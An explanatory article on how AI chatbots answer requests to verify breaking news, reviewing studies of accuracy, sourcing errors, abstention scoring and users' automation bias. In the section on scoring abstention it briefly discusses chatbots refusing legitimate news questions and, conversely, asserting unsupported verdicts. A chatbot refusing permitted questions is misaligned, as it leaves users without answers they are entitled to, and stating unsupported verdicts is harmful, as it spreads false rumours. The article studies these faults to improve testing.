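# How AI chatbots should answer when users ask them to settle breaking news

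## What users ask for and how a chatbot produces an answer

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to continue a passage word by word. Most can also search the web, so people ask them about breaking news, meaning events from the last hours or days whose basic facts reporters and officials are still establishing. Users often ask whether something they have just seen is true. A good reply depends on what information a chatbot can get so soon after an event and how firmly it should state its answer.

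In a hypothetical case, an explosion damages a railway station at 14:10. Ten minutes later, a post with a shaky video begins to spread. Its caption says that the bomber belonged to a certain political movement and that police have confirmed twelve deaths. A user pastes the post into a chatbot and asks, "Is this true?"

### Finding, summarising and ruling

That question can mean three things. The user may want the model to find reports for them to read. They may want a summary of the reports. Or they may want the model to settle the matter by stating whether police confirmed twelve deaths and whether the movement planted a bomb.

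A search for reports fails if it misses one that matters, and a summary fails if it misstates a report. A summary can still be accurate when the report it describes is wrong. A ruling produces a verdict that a claim is true, false or not yet established, and it fails if the facts turn out otherwise, regardless of what the reports contained. Only a ruling makes the model an arbiter, because it requires the model to endorse one account over the others.

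A model can give a verdict when the user only wanted a summary, just by leaving out an attribution. For example, "Two local papers report twelve deaths, both citing the same post" is a summary, but shortening it to "Twelve people died" makes it a verdict.

The latest Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. That last use is the closest to asking for a ruling, though it concerns an outlet rather than a particular claim. It ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. A model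 may also have trouble finding sound local reporting in those places.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified the user messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of conversations, and users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. The collections are not a representative sample of users. Zu used one of them to compare messages before and after the Associated Press called the US presidential election on 6 November 2024. Americans did not bring up politics much more often after the call, but their political messages contained more opinion, more emotion and more extreme positions. Conversations from outside the United States showed no comparable shift. If that pattern holds for other events, users who ask a chatbot to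 settle political breaking news are more likely than usual to be hoping for a particular answer.

### How many people ask

Estimates of chatbot use for news range from 1% to 15%, depending on the question. In the Digital News Report, weekly use for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a similar 9% from a separate survey in six countries, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

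In the United States, Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 3% do so often, and 65% never do. But Press Gazette concluded from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report that such use is not rising in the UK and the US. Both findings could be right, because Pew counted occasional users while the Reuters Institute counted use in a given week. Pew also did its survey in late August, two months after the Digital News Report came out.

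For breaking news, the share looks tiny. St. Aubin (2026), in *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, found that 1% of US adults go first to a chatbot, compared with 36% who go to a preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. Pew collected those answers in December 2025, before much of the recent growth. The 1% also excludes people like the user in the station example, who went to social media first and then took what they found to the chatbot.

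Survey figures for "news" use probably also miss some fact-checking. In Simon's survey, 18% of respondents used AI to answer factual questions, twice the share who used it for news, and someone who checks a rumour could easily report it as a factual question. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for such information, most of them about candidates or issues. Fingerlakes1.com's account of the same Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), lists fact-checking as another of the most common purposes. X users also ask Grok for fact-checks in public, underneath the post in question.

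Many more people encounter AI text without using a chatbot. About 57% of Simon's respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in search results in the past week, and *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to the Reuters Institute chapter, Google disables the Overviews for certain news queries, particularly on breaking or developing events, and shows a row of original articles instead. Summaries still appear for background searches on the same story. Someone who searched for the station explosion would probably see headlines, while someone who searched for the history of the accused movement might well get a machine-written answer.

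### From training to reply

Several steps lie between the user's question and the reply, and fresh news can go missing or change shape at each of them.

The developer trained the model long before the explosion, on text collected up to a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has little or no information from after that date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026 with questions about each day's BBC reporting, all of it published after the models' cutoffs. With web search switched off, models still picked the right answer out of five 51–61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. General knowledge helps a model guess well, but its guesses are far too unreliable to settle a rumour, and the chatbot can present a guess in the same assured tone as a fact it has looked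 up.

To answer questions about events after its training cutoff, a model needs retrieval, which means searching for pages when the user asks and reading them before answering. Some products search every time, while others let the model decide or give the user a switch. A pasted post is risky because it gives the model something to comment on without searching. The model can discuss the post's plausibility, tone or spelling, and its answer can look like a fact-check even though it looked nothing up.

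If the model does search, it has to turn the message into a query. If it copies the post's own words, "police confirm twelve dead", it will tend to find pages that repeat the phrase and may miss a police statement that uses only the word "casualties". Language also affects which pages a search finds. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The models wrote and reasoned well enough in Hindi, but their searches led them to English pages, which reported different details.

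The search service then returns a ranked list of pages. It can list only pages its crawler has already visited, which may exclude every good report fifteen minutes after an event. Paywalls and licensing terms can exclude others. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that any provider with a more permissive crawling agreement with the BBC had an advantage in their test. They also found that different chatbots relied on substantially different sources when asked about the same events. Two people who ask different chatbots the same question at the same time may therefore get answers based on different evidence, with no sign of this on the screen.

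Next the model reads text from some of the pages, and it can take its answer from the wrong statement. The figure of twelve might come from an early version of an article that the newspaper has since corrected, or from an explosion at another station last year. Suzgun and colleagues use the term "evidence binding" for tying an answer to the specific statement in the specific source that the question requires. In their test, over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or failed to find relevant content. When a model had a correct page, it usually took the right answer from it. Developers therefore can't fix most mistakes about fresh news just by making a model more fluent or more logical.

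When a chatbot condenses its sources into a reply, it can easily drop the words that express uncertainty. "Police are checking reports of deaths" can become "police report deaths". The reply also tends to omit the time of each report, and it doesn't update after it is sent. If police announce at 16:00 that nobody died, a user who asked at 14:25 still has the old answer on the screen and may already have forwarded it.

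### Why a developing event is a special case

Everything so far assumes that the right answer exists somewhere on the web. It always did in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, because they wrote each question from an article that BBC journalists had already published. At 14:25 there may be no page with the correct death toll for the station, because nobody yet knows how many people died, and better retrieval cannot fix that.

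Early accounts are also incomplete, and it is hard to tell from an account what it leaves out. A witness reports hearing one or two bangs, and a hospital counts the patients who reached it but not those who went elsewhere. Even if every account is honest, a summary of them all can be badly wrong about the event.

Then outlets copy one another. A news agency sends out a line, and dozens of sites publish it within minutes, some without credit. By 15:00 the model's search may turn up forty pages with the figure of twelve, all of which come from a single officer's remark or from the original post. The model should count only independent sources, meaning those that learned of the fact themselves and did not copy another. A claim that rests on one or very few original accounts is thinly sourced, however many pages repeat it. If the model counts each page as a separate confirmation, it will be most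 confident about whatever spread fastest.

Professional fact-checks come too late for this user, because a fact-checker has to reach the police, work out where the video was filmed and look for older copies of it, which can take hours or days. A search in the first half hour will therefore usually find the claim but no check of it. The lack of a check is very little evidence either way, since false rumours and true reports both start out unchecked. A model that calls every unconfirmed claim false would have denied many real attacks in their first hour.

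The model can still abstain, which means declining to call a claim true or false because the evidence does not support either answer. This leaves the user without the answer they wanted, but an abstention can still be informative. Someone whose sister takes the 14:05 train will find it far more useful if the model also states what is established (there was an explosion; police have given no death toll) than if it only says "I can't verify this".

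### Calibration, automation bias and the word "neutral"

It is hard to judge from a single answer whether a chatbot was right to give a verdict or to abstain. Many answers together can be used to measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove right. Suppose a model uses "almost certainly true" to indicate a chance of about 95%. If 95 in 100 claims described this way prove right when the news is a week old, but only 70 in 100 when it is an hour old, the phrase is accurate for settled news and misleading for breaking news, a difference that an average over both would hide.

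Miscalibration does more harm when users do not check answers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, even when there is reason to doubt it. The surveys do not measure this tendency directly. In Simon's data, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, but only 21% of respondents said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources, and 64% cited speed and ease. The Reuters Institute found a lower level of trust, 44%, but it asked chatbot users in general about news from chatbots. Across 27 markets, it found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so by their own account more than half of these users do not regularly open it. This could reflect automation bias, but it could equally be that users have found the answers good enough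 for what they need.

Users may also accept a ruling because they think the chatbot is neutral, which can mean at least three things. The first is having no stake in the outcome. The model gains nothing if the movement turns out to be guilty, though the company that builds and sells it may well have interests, most plainly in stories about itself. The second is treating sides alike, so that the movement's supporters and opponents get answers of equal depth, quality and willingness to engage. Developers often call this even-handedness. The third is drawing on a balanced set of sources, so that they do not all come from one camp, country or language.

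A model can have any of these properties without the others. A model that has no stake in a dispute and is courteous to both sides may still base its answer on six articles from the same side, because its search service ranked them highest. Neutrality in any of these senses also does not make a verdict correct. If the government counts twelve dead and the opposition counts forty, a model that gives both figures equal space treats the sides alike, but the user still does not know how many people died.

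## How accurate chatbots are on recent news

In one large study, the best chatbots answered about 95% of questions on the day's news correctly. In another, 45% of chatbots' answers to news questions had a serious fault. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Neither study covers the station example, where a user asks about a rumour fifteen minutes after the event, but together they give a good idea of what chatbots do well and badly.

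### Multiple-choice questions on the day's reporting

The 95% figure comes from a test that Suzgun and colleagues ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services, in English (for the US and Canada), French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote 25 questions per service from those articles, which made 150 questions a day and 2,100 in total. Six chatbots answered every question, giving 12,600 answers.

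Each question asked for one concrete detail, such as a figure, a place or a person's exact words. One asked what cut short NASA's first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II mission (a hydrogen leak). Each question had five options, four of which were plausible but wrong, such as a number slightly off or a total for the wrong group. Every question gave the day's date, and the chatbots could search the web.

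| Model | Released | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | March 2025 | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

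At these rates, a user of Gemini 3 Flash would get a wrong answer about once in 22 questions, and a user of GPT-5 about once in 7. The order of the top two models means little, because less than a point separates them and Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it wrote itself. In 2022 the best search-equipped systems scored about 60% on RealTimeQA, a benchmark built from weekly news quizzes, and by 2024 they had reached the low 80s. RealTimeQA's questions differ too much from these for an exact comparison, but chatbots have clearly become much better at finding a fact within hours of its publication.

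Every model was least accurate in Hindi. The average was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages, so Hindi speakers were roughly twice as likely to get a wrong answer. Much of this gap comes from searches that led to English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English maritime sites gave 10–12%, and the answer used the English figure. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scores were all within 2.4 points of English, so asking in a language other than English doesn't by itself explain the gap.

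Two features of the test probably widened the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled worse in every language, though this topic mix explains only a small part of the gap. Suzgun and colleagues also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the search results towards English pages, so a user in Delhi might get somewhat better answers.

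### The same questions without options

Someone who asks a chatbot about an explosion doesn't give it five answers to choose from. Options help a model even when its search has failed, because it can rule some of them out. To measure the effect, Suzgun and colleagues took questions from one more day, 6 April 2026, and asked the same chatbots each one with and without the options. Three language models graded the open answers against the BBC's, and all three agreed in 95% of cases.

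Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to 70–71% without them. Weaker models lost more, with drops of about 22 points for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Subtracting these drops from the two-week scores would put the three best models between 82% and 84%, though this is a rough guess because it mixes results from different days.

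The graders accepted paraphrases and rounded numbers, but they marked "I could not find this" as wrong. The 30% failure rate therefore includes both false statements and honest reports that a search found nothing. The difference is large for a user checking a rumour, because a false answer can lead them to spread it, while an honest non-answer usually won't.

### Where the errors came from

The six chatbots made 1,497 errors in the two-week test. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the errors into eight types by majority vote.

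| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The model answered from a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but garbled its final answer | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
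| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The top two rows, 71.5% of the total, are retrieval errors. The three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 55% of them, so the smaller shares are approximate.

Wrong answers drawn from a related source are the hardest for users to catch, because they are fluent and often cite a real page. For example, when asked how many of the nine people killed in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, were children, GPT-5 answered five and cited *People* magazine, while the BBC had reported six.

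Other errors would have misled nobody, or were arguably not errors. GPT-5 chose the letter for India's Ministry of External Affairs, but then explained correctly that the country's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat. When asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from season figures on Wikipedia and chose "five million". The answer key had "about six million", from a BBC article. Grok may well have been closer to the truth. Answers in this test are marked correct if they match the BBC article, and such answers are usually but not always true.

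Multiple-choice questions can hide dropped qualifiers, so the low share of these mistakes may not hold for breaking news. A model that only has to pick option B has little opportunity to drop the words that express uncertainty. The share for dates is also too low, according to Suzgun and colleagues, because many confusions about dates were counted in the second row of the table. For example, a model might mistake the day an article appeared for the day of the event.

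### Journalists' ratings of full answers

The 45% figure is based on full answers of the kind users read. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the study.

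In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 answers to local ones, without knowing which chatbot had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy and context, whether its cited sources supported its claims, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

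Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant issue. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. These shares overlap because one answer can have several issues. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three, mostly because it gave no usable link or a link that did not support the claim. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall to about 34%. On accuracy alone, leaving aside direct quotations, the journalists rated 50% of answers completely accurate, 31% slightly inaccurate and 17% significantly inaccurate, according to counts in the report's appendix. They could not decide on the rest.

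Chatbots had the most trouble with questions about changing or intricate stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one account, which can easily produce a wrong death toll. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

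The raters worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, since public broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience and the same report urges regulators to act. The blind ratings and a second check of every significant issue reduce this problem but don't remove it. A broken link may also seem worse to the publisher whose name is on it than to a user who only wants to know whether a rumour is true. On the other hand, the EBU had to set its questions well in advance and acknowledges that they probably included few stories that were still developing when the chatbots answered. The results could easily have been worse on such stories.

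The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so its figures serve best as a baseline for the free products of mid-2025. The only comparison over time is limited to BBC questions. On those questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers six months later, even though the BBC had used paid versions of some products in the earlier round. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

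### How both figures can be right

Suppose the BBC reports, the day after the station explosion, that police have confirmed three deaths and do not yet know the cause. A user asks a chatbot how many people died. The chatbot replies that a bomb at the station killed three people, and links to a BBC live page that no longer shows the death toll.

In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the question would come with options such as two, three, four, seven and twelve. The model would pick three and get full marks. A journalist using the EBU's criteria would mark the word "bomb" as a significant inaccuracy, because police have not called it one and a political movement is accused of planting it. The journalist would also find that the link doesn't support the figure. Both grades are reasonable, but if every answer were like this one, the Suzgun test would show 100% accuracy and the EBU study would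 find a significant issue in every answer.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as one error. Suzgun and colleagues scored one detail per question, while the EBU counted an answer as faulty if anything in it was seriously wrong on any criterion. If a model gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 40% of answers containing ten facts will have at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real errors tend to occur together, because one bad source can spoil several facts, so the true share would be somewhat lower but could still be large.

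Sourcing matters too, since it was the most common fault in the EBU study and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure it. Counting sourcing errors can even reverse a ranking. Gemini came last overall in the EBU study, but it had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy of the four chatbots, at 14% against 16–20% for the others. In the February test, newer Gemini models came first and third.

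The studies also differ in date, model and grader. The EBU's ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o, and eight months later Suzgun and colleagues tested mostly newer models. Journalists graded the EBU's answers, while Suzgun and colleagues used an answer key and, for the open answers, language models. The results are much closer for factual accuracy in open answers than the headline figures are. About 30% of answers failed in the one-day check by Suzgun and colleagues, and about 20% had a significant accuracy problem in the EBU study. These two measures also differ, but 20–30% is a better starting point than 5% or 45% for estimating roughly how often a mid-2025 or early-2026 chatbot got a news answer materially wrong.

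### What a fair test needs

A fair test of how well chatbots settle breaking news would take parts from both designs and add some that neither has.

Testers should write questions on the day they ask them, as Suzgun and colleagues did, because a question written weeks earlier is about a story that has mostly settled. Same-day questions are still too easy if they all come from published articles, since a correct answer then always exists, so some should be about facts nobody has established yet. For each of those, testers need a timed record of what police, hospitals and reporters had published by the time the chatbot was asked. The EBU partly did this by telling its journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the date the chatbot gave it.

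The answers should be open-ended, which makes grading laborious. Feedback from the EBU's journalists suggests that checking a single answer could take several hours. Grading with language models takes far less work, but when three models agree, they may all be making the same mistake, and Suzgun and colleagues had no human grades to compare with the models' grades. A workable compromise is to have models grade everything and journalists regrade a random sample. The graders should also mark each claim separately, so that a wrong death toll does not count the same as a misspelt street name.

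Testers should use the consumer product as well as the developer interface, which lets a program send questions to a model without using the app. The February test used the developer interface. An app can add different hidden instructions, use a cheaper model or skip the search. For instance, xAI keeps separate instructions for Grok on X, on its own website and in voice mode, so Grok's 95% may not apply to the fact-checks it posts under other people's messages. The developer interface is still useful because testers can fix a model version and run the same questions again later. If the two routes give different results, the developer should check the app's instructions and search settings.

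#### Scoring abstention

Most accuracy scores give no credit for declining to answer, so guessing can raise a chatbot's score but never lower it. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots with provably false claims from the news. The chatbots answered every prompt and gave false information 35% of the time. A year earlier they had declined to answer 31% of the prompts, as the EBU notes, and had given false information about half as often. A score that counted only correct answers would have missed much of this increase in false information, because it would have treated a false answer the same as no answer.

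One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 0, as in ordinary accuracy scores, any guess is worth making. With *k* = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, and with *k* = 9, only if it is more than 90% likely. The value of *k* should depend on how much harm a false verdict does, and it should be high for an accusation of mass murder.

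This rule alone would reward a model that abstained whenever a question looked hard. The EBU's companion toolkit for developers lists refusal of legitimate news questions as a fault, alongside an over-confident tone, and a fair score has to catch both. That requires grading each reply against the evidence available when the user asked:

| Evidence when the user asks | Reply: "Three people died" | Reply: "No death toll is established" |
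|---|---|---|
| Police have confirmed three deaths | Correct | Unjustified abstention |
| One unsourced post mentions three deaths | Unsupported, even if it later proves true | Justified abstention |

The bottom left cell is the most likely to cause argument. A model that repeats an unsourced post may turn out to be right, but it would have given the same answer if the post had been false. Over many events, such a model would spread a lot of false rumours.

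#### Asking again as the facts change

Measuring how quickly a chatbot picks up a correction requires asking it the same question repeatedly. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed, among other things, whether the answers were current and stayed consistent. Full Fact staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure.

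Those questions were about matters such as voter ID and asylum support, where a daily check is frequent enough. For an explosion, testers would need to ask every few minutes at first, then every hour, then daily for a week or so. They could measure how long the chatbot keeps giving an old death toll after police correct it. They should also ask several times within the same minute. If the answer changes when no new information has come out, the change is random variation, which a user who asked only once could not detect.

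#### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot answers 120 of 150 questions correctly, which is 80%. The usual 95% margin of error, for accuracy *p* on *n* questions, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/150) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points. The chatbot's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. A rival that scored 85% on a similar set might be no better.

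Most of the chatbots in the free-response check by Suzgun and colleagues answered 150 questions, so their scores have margins of about this size. Each language had only 25 questions, so the margin for a single language grows to about 16 points. On that day, GPT-5 scored 32 points lower in Arabic without answer options than with them, a difference of eight questions. The margin for the full two-week test, which had 2,100 questions, is 1.7 points.

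Even these margins are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty-five questions written from fifteen articles aren't independent, since a model that can't find one article may miss two or three questions at once. Spreading the questions over many days and events helps more than writing extra questions about the same events. Halving the margin takes four times as many independent questions.

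### Newer models and later tests

Developers have since replaced all six models in the February test. GPT-5 already had a successor, GPT-5.2, two months before the test began. Suzgun and colleagues included GPT-4o mini only as an older, smaller reference. The EBU's results were also dated by the time the report came out, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the free version of ChatGPT.

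Newer models probably do better on the same questions. It is hard to say how much better, because most errors in February came from retrieval, which depends on the search service as well as the model.

A later test, for which NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to write questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, gave encouraging results. The test used 30 questions on six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and avoided repeating them uncritically more often than search engines did, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

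Thirty questions are too few to rank the chatbots, since the margin of error on a score of 80% would be about 14 points. All the questions were also based on false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored very well. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking news, where some shocking reports are true. Full Fact (2026) got less reassuring results in the same month, with several models giving false information about viral claims and fake content.

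*Introducing NewsBench* reports a much larger test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The test covered 12,542 answers from four chatbots to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

This is nearly the reverse of the order in February, when Grok was close to the top and GPT-5 was second to last. The tests used different model versions and questions, and Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single error, such as a share price off by a few dollars. This rule puts chatbots that write longer answers at a disadvantage. A model that gets 95% of individual facts right and puts ten of them in each answer would get about 40% of its answers wrong. Claude's error rate of 41% is close to that,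 so it does not contradict its 90% in February.

Forum AI also relied on AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. Because they disagreed on the other 14% of judgements, grading mistakes could exceed ChatGPT's entire 9% error rate. Forum AI tested a more recent model, so part of ChatGPT's lead could be real improvement, but the data do not separate this from the effects of answer length and grading. Until someone tests successive versions with the same questions and grading, a developer should not use either ranking to pick a chatbot for breaking news.

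## How far users rely on the answer

If chatbots get roughly 20–30% of news answers materially wrong, the damage depends on how many of those errors users catch. Researchers studied the same problem in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. More recent experiments suggest that people tend to move towards a language model's fact-checking verdict whether or not it is right.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

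*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who described automation bias as a mental shortcut that leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice, for example by forwarding a false death toll because the chatbot confirmed it. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, if the chatbot doesn't mention that the station video is two years old, the user may never think to check its date.

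*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants wrote prescriptions with or without software that warns of errors. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

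Users can also go wrong by rejecting a right answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts how, in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation, which includes relying on it too much, from its disuse, which means neglecting it when it would help. Lee and See later made appropriate reliance the goal. Trust calibration means matching a user's reliance to how reliable the system is on the question at hand. It is separate from the model's own calibration, because a user can ignore the model's confidence even when it is stated accurately.

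Users' reliance should match the chatbot's accuracy on the question at hand, not just its average accuracy. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its answers, picked at random. The user accepts a wrong answer 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and rejects a right one another 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). The user is therefore mistaken 18% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who believes every answer. Rejecting answers reduces mistakes only if most of the rejected answers are wrong, so a study of reliance should report how often people accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones.

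Findings from clinics may not carry over to chatbots. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people in the older studies often couldn't check the machine when they had to make a decision, while a chatbot user can search the web or ask again. The paper also notes that the older studies don't directly test whether trust makes people check less in everyday chatbot use.

Making answers easy to check doesn't seem to solve the problem, though. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on wrong answers. Some checked a chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

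*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study that planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and measured how much they ended up in users' finished work. The study had 77 participants, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who relied most on the chatbot copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task first. Some hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

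### How far a verdict moves trust in a headline

The most relevant recent evidence on news comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which reports two experiments with 705 US adults in total. Each participant rated eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again.

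The chatbots ran on GPT 5.1 with live web search. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect a left-leaning view, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both were told to open with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", to cite at least three sources, and to include one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes, where possible. All the first replies opened with a verdict, and about 94% cited at least three sources. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, one after the other. In the second, 293 people chose one.

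The table gives the average change in trust after the conversation.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

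A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered participants' trust in the headline about as much as a right verdict raised it. It was harder to persuade participants to believe a false headline, perhaps because many of the false headlines already looked implausible.

He and colleagues also report effect sizes as Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen rating from one set is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means no shift and 1 means no overlap. Ignoring the sign, the effect sizes for right verdicts were 0.47 and 0.54 on true headlines and 0.37 and 0.41 on false ones. For wrong verdicts, they were 0.37 and 0.42 on true headlines, but only 0.19 and 0.14 on false ones. The 0.14 effect only just reached statistical significance.

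An answer of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust in headlines, including true ones in the first experiment, although the drop was not always significant. This is a problem for breaking news, where abstaining is often right. Users may take "unverifiable" to mean "probably false", so a model that correctly abstains could still make them doubt a real attack.

The size of these shifts is somewhat uncertain. Everyone talked to a chatbot between the two ratings, so there is no comparison group to show how much people would have changed their minds anyway, or how many gave the rating they thought the researchers wanted. The wrong verdicts were also not assigned at random, and may have occurred on headlines that confused the participants too. All the headlines were up to six months old and had already been reported on or fact-checked, so nobody had to judge a rumour from the past hour.

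#### The chatbot's politics

The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose negligibly more when the chatbot shared the participant's leaning (a Cliff's delta of about 0.1). The difference was larger only when a true headline was politically distant from the participant. Trust then rose less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as closer to the middle (a delta of 0.27). For false headlines, the perceived politics of the chatbot had no detectable effect.

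Participants did care which chatbot they used. After seeing only a list of example outlets for each, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand similarly suggests that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok rather than Perplexity.

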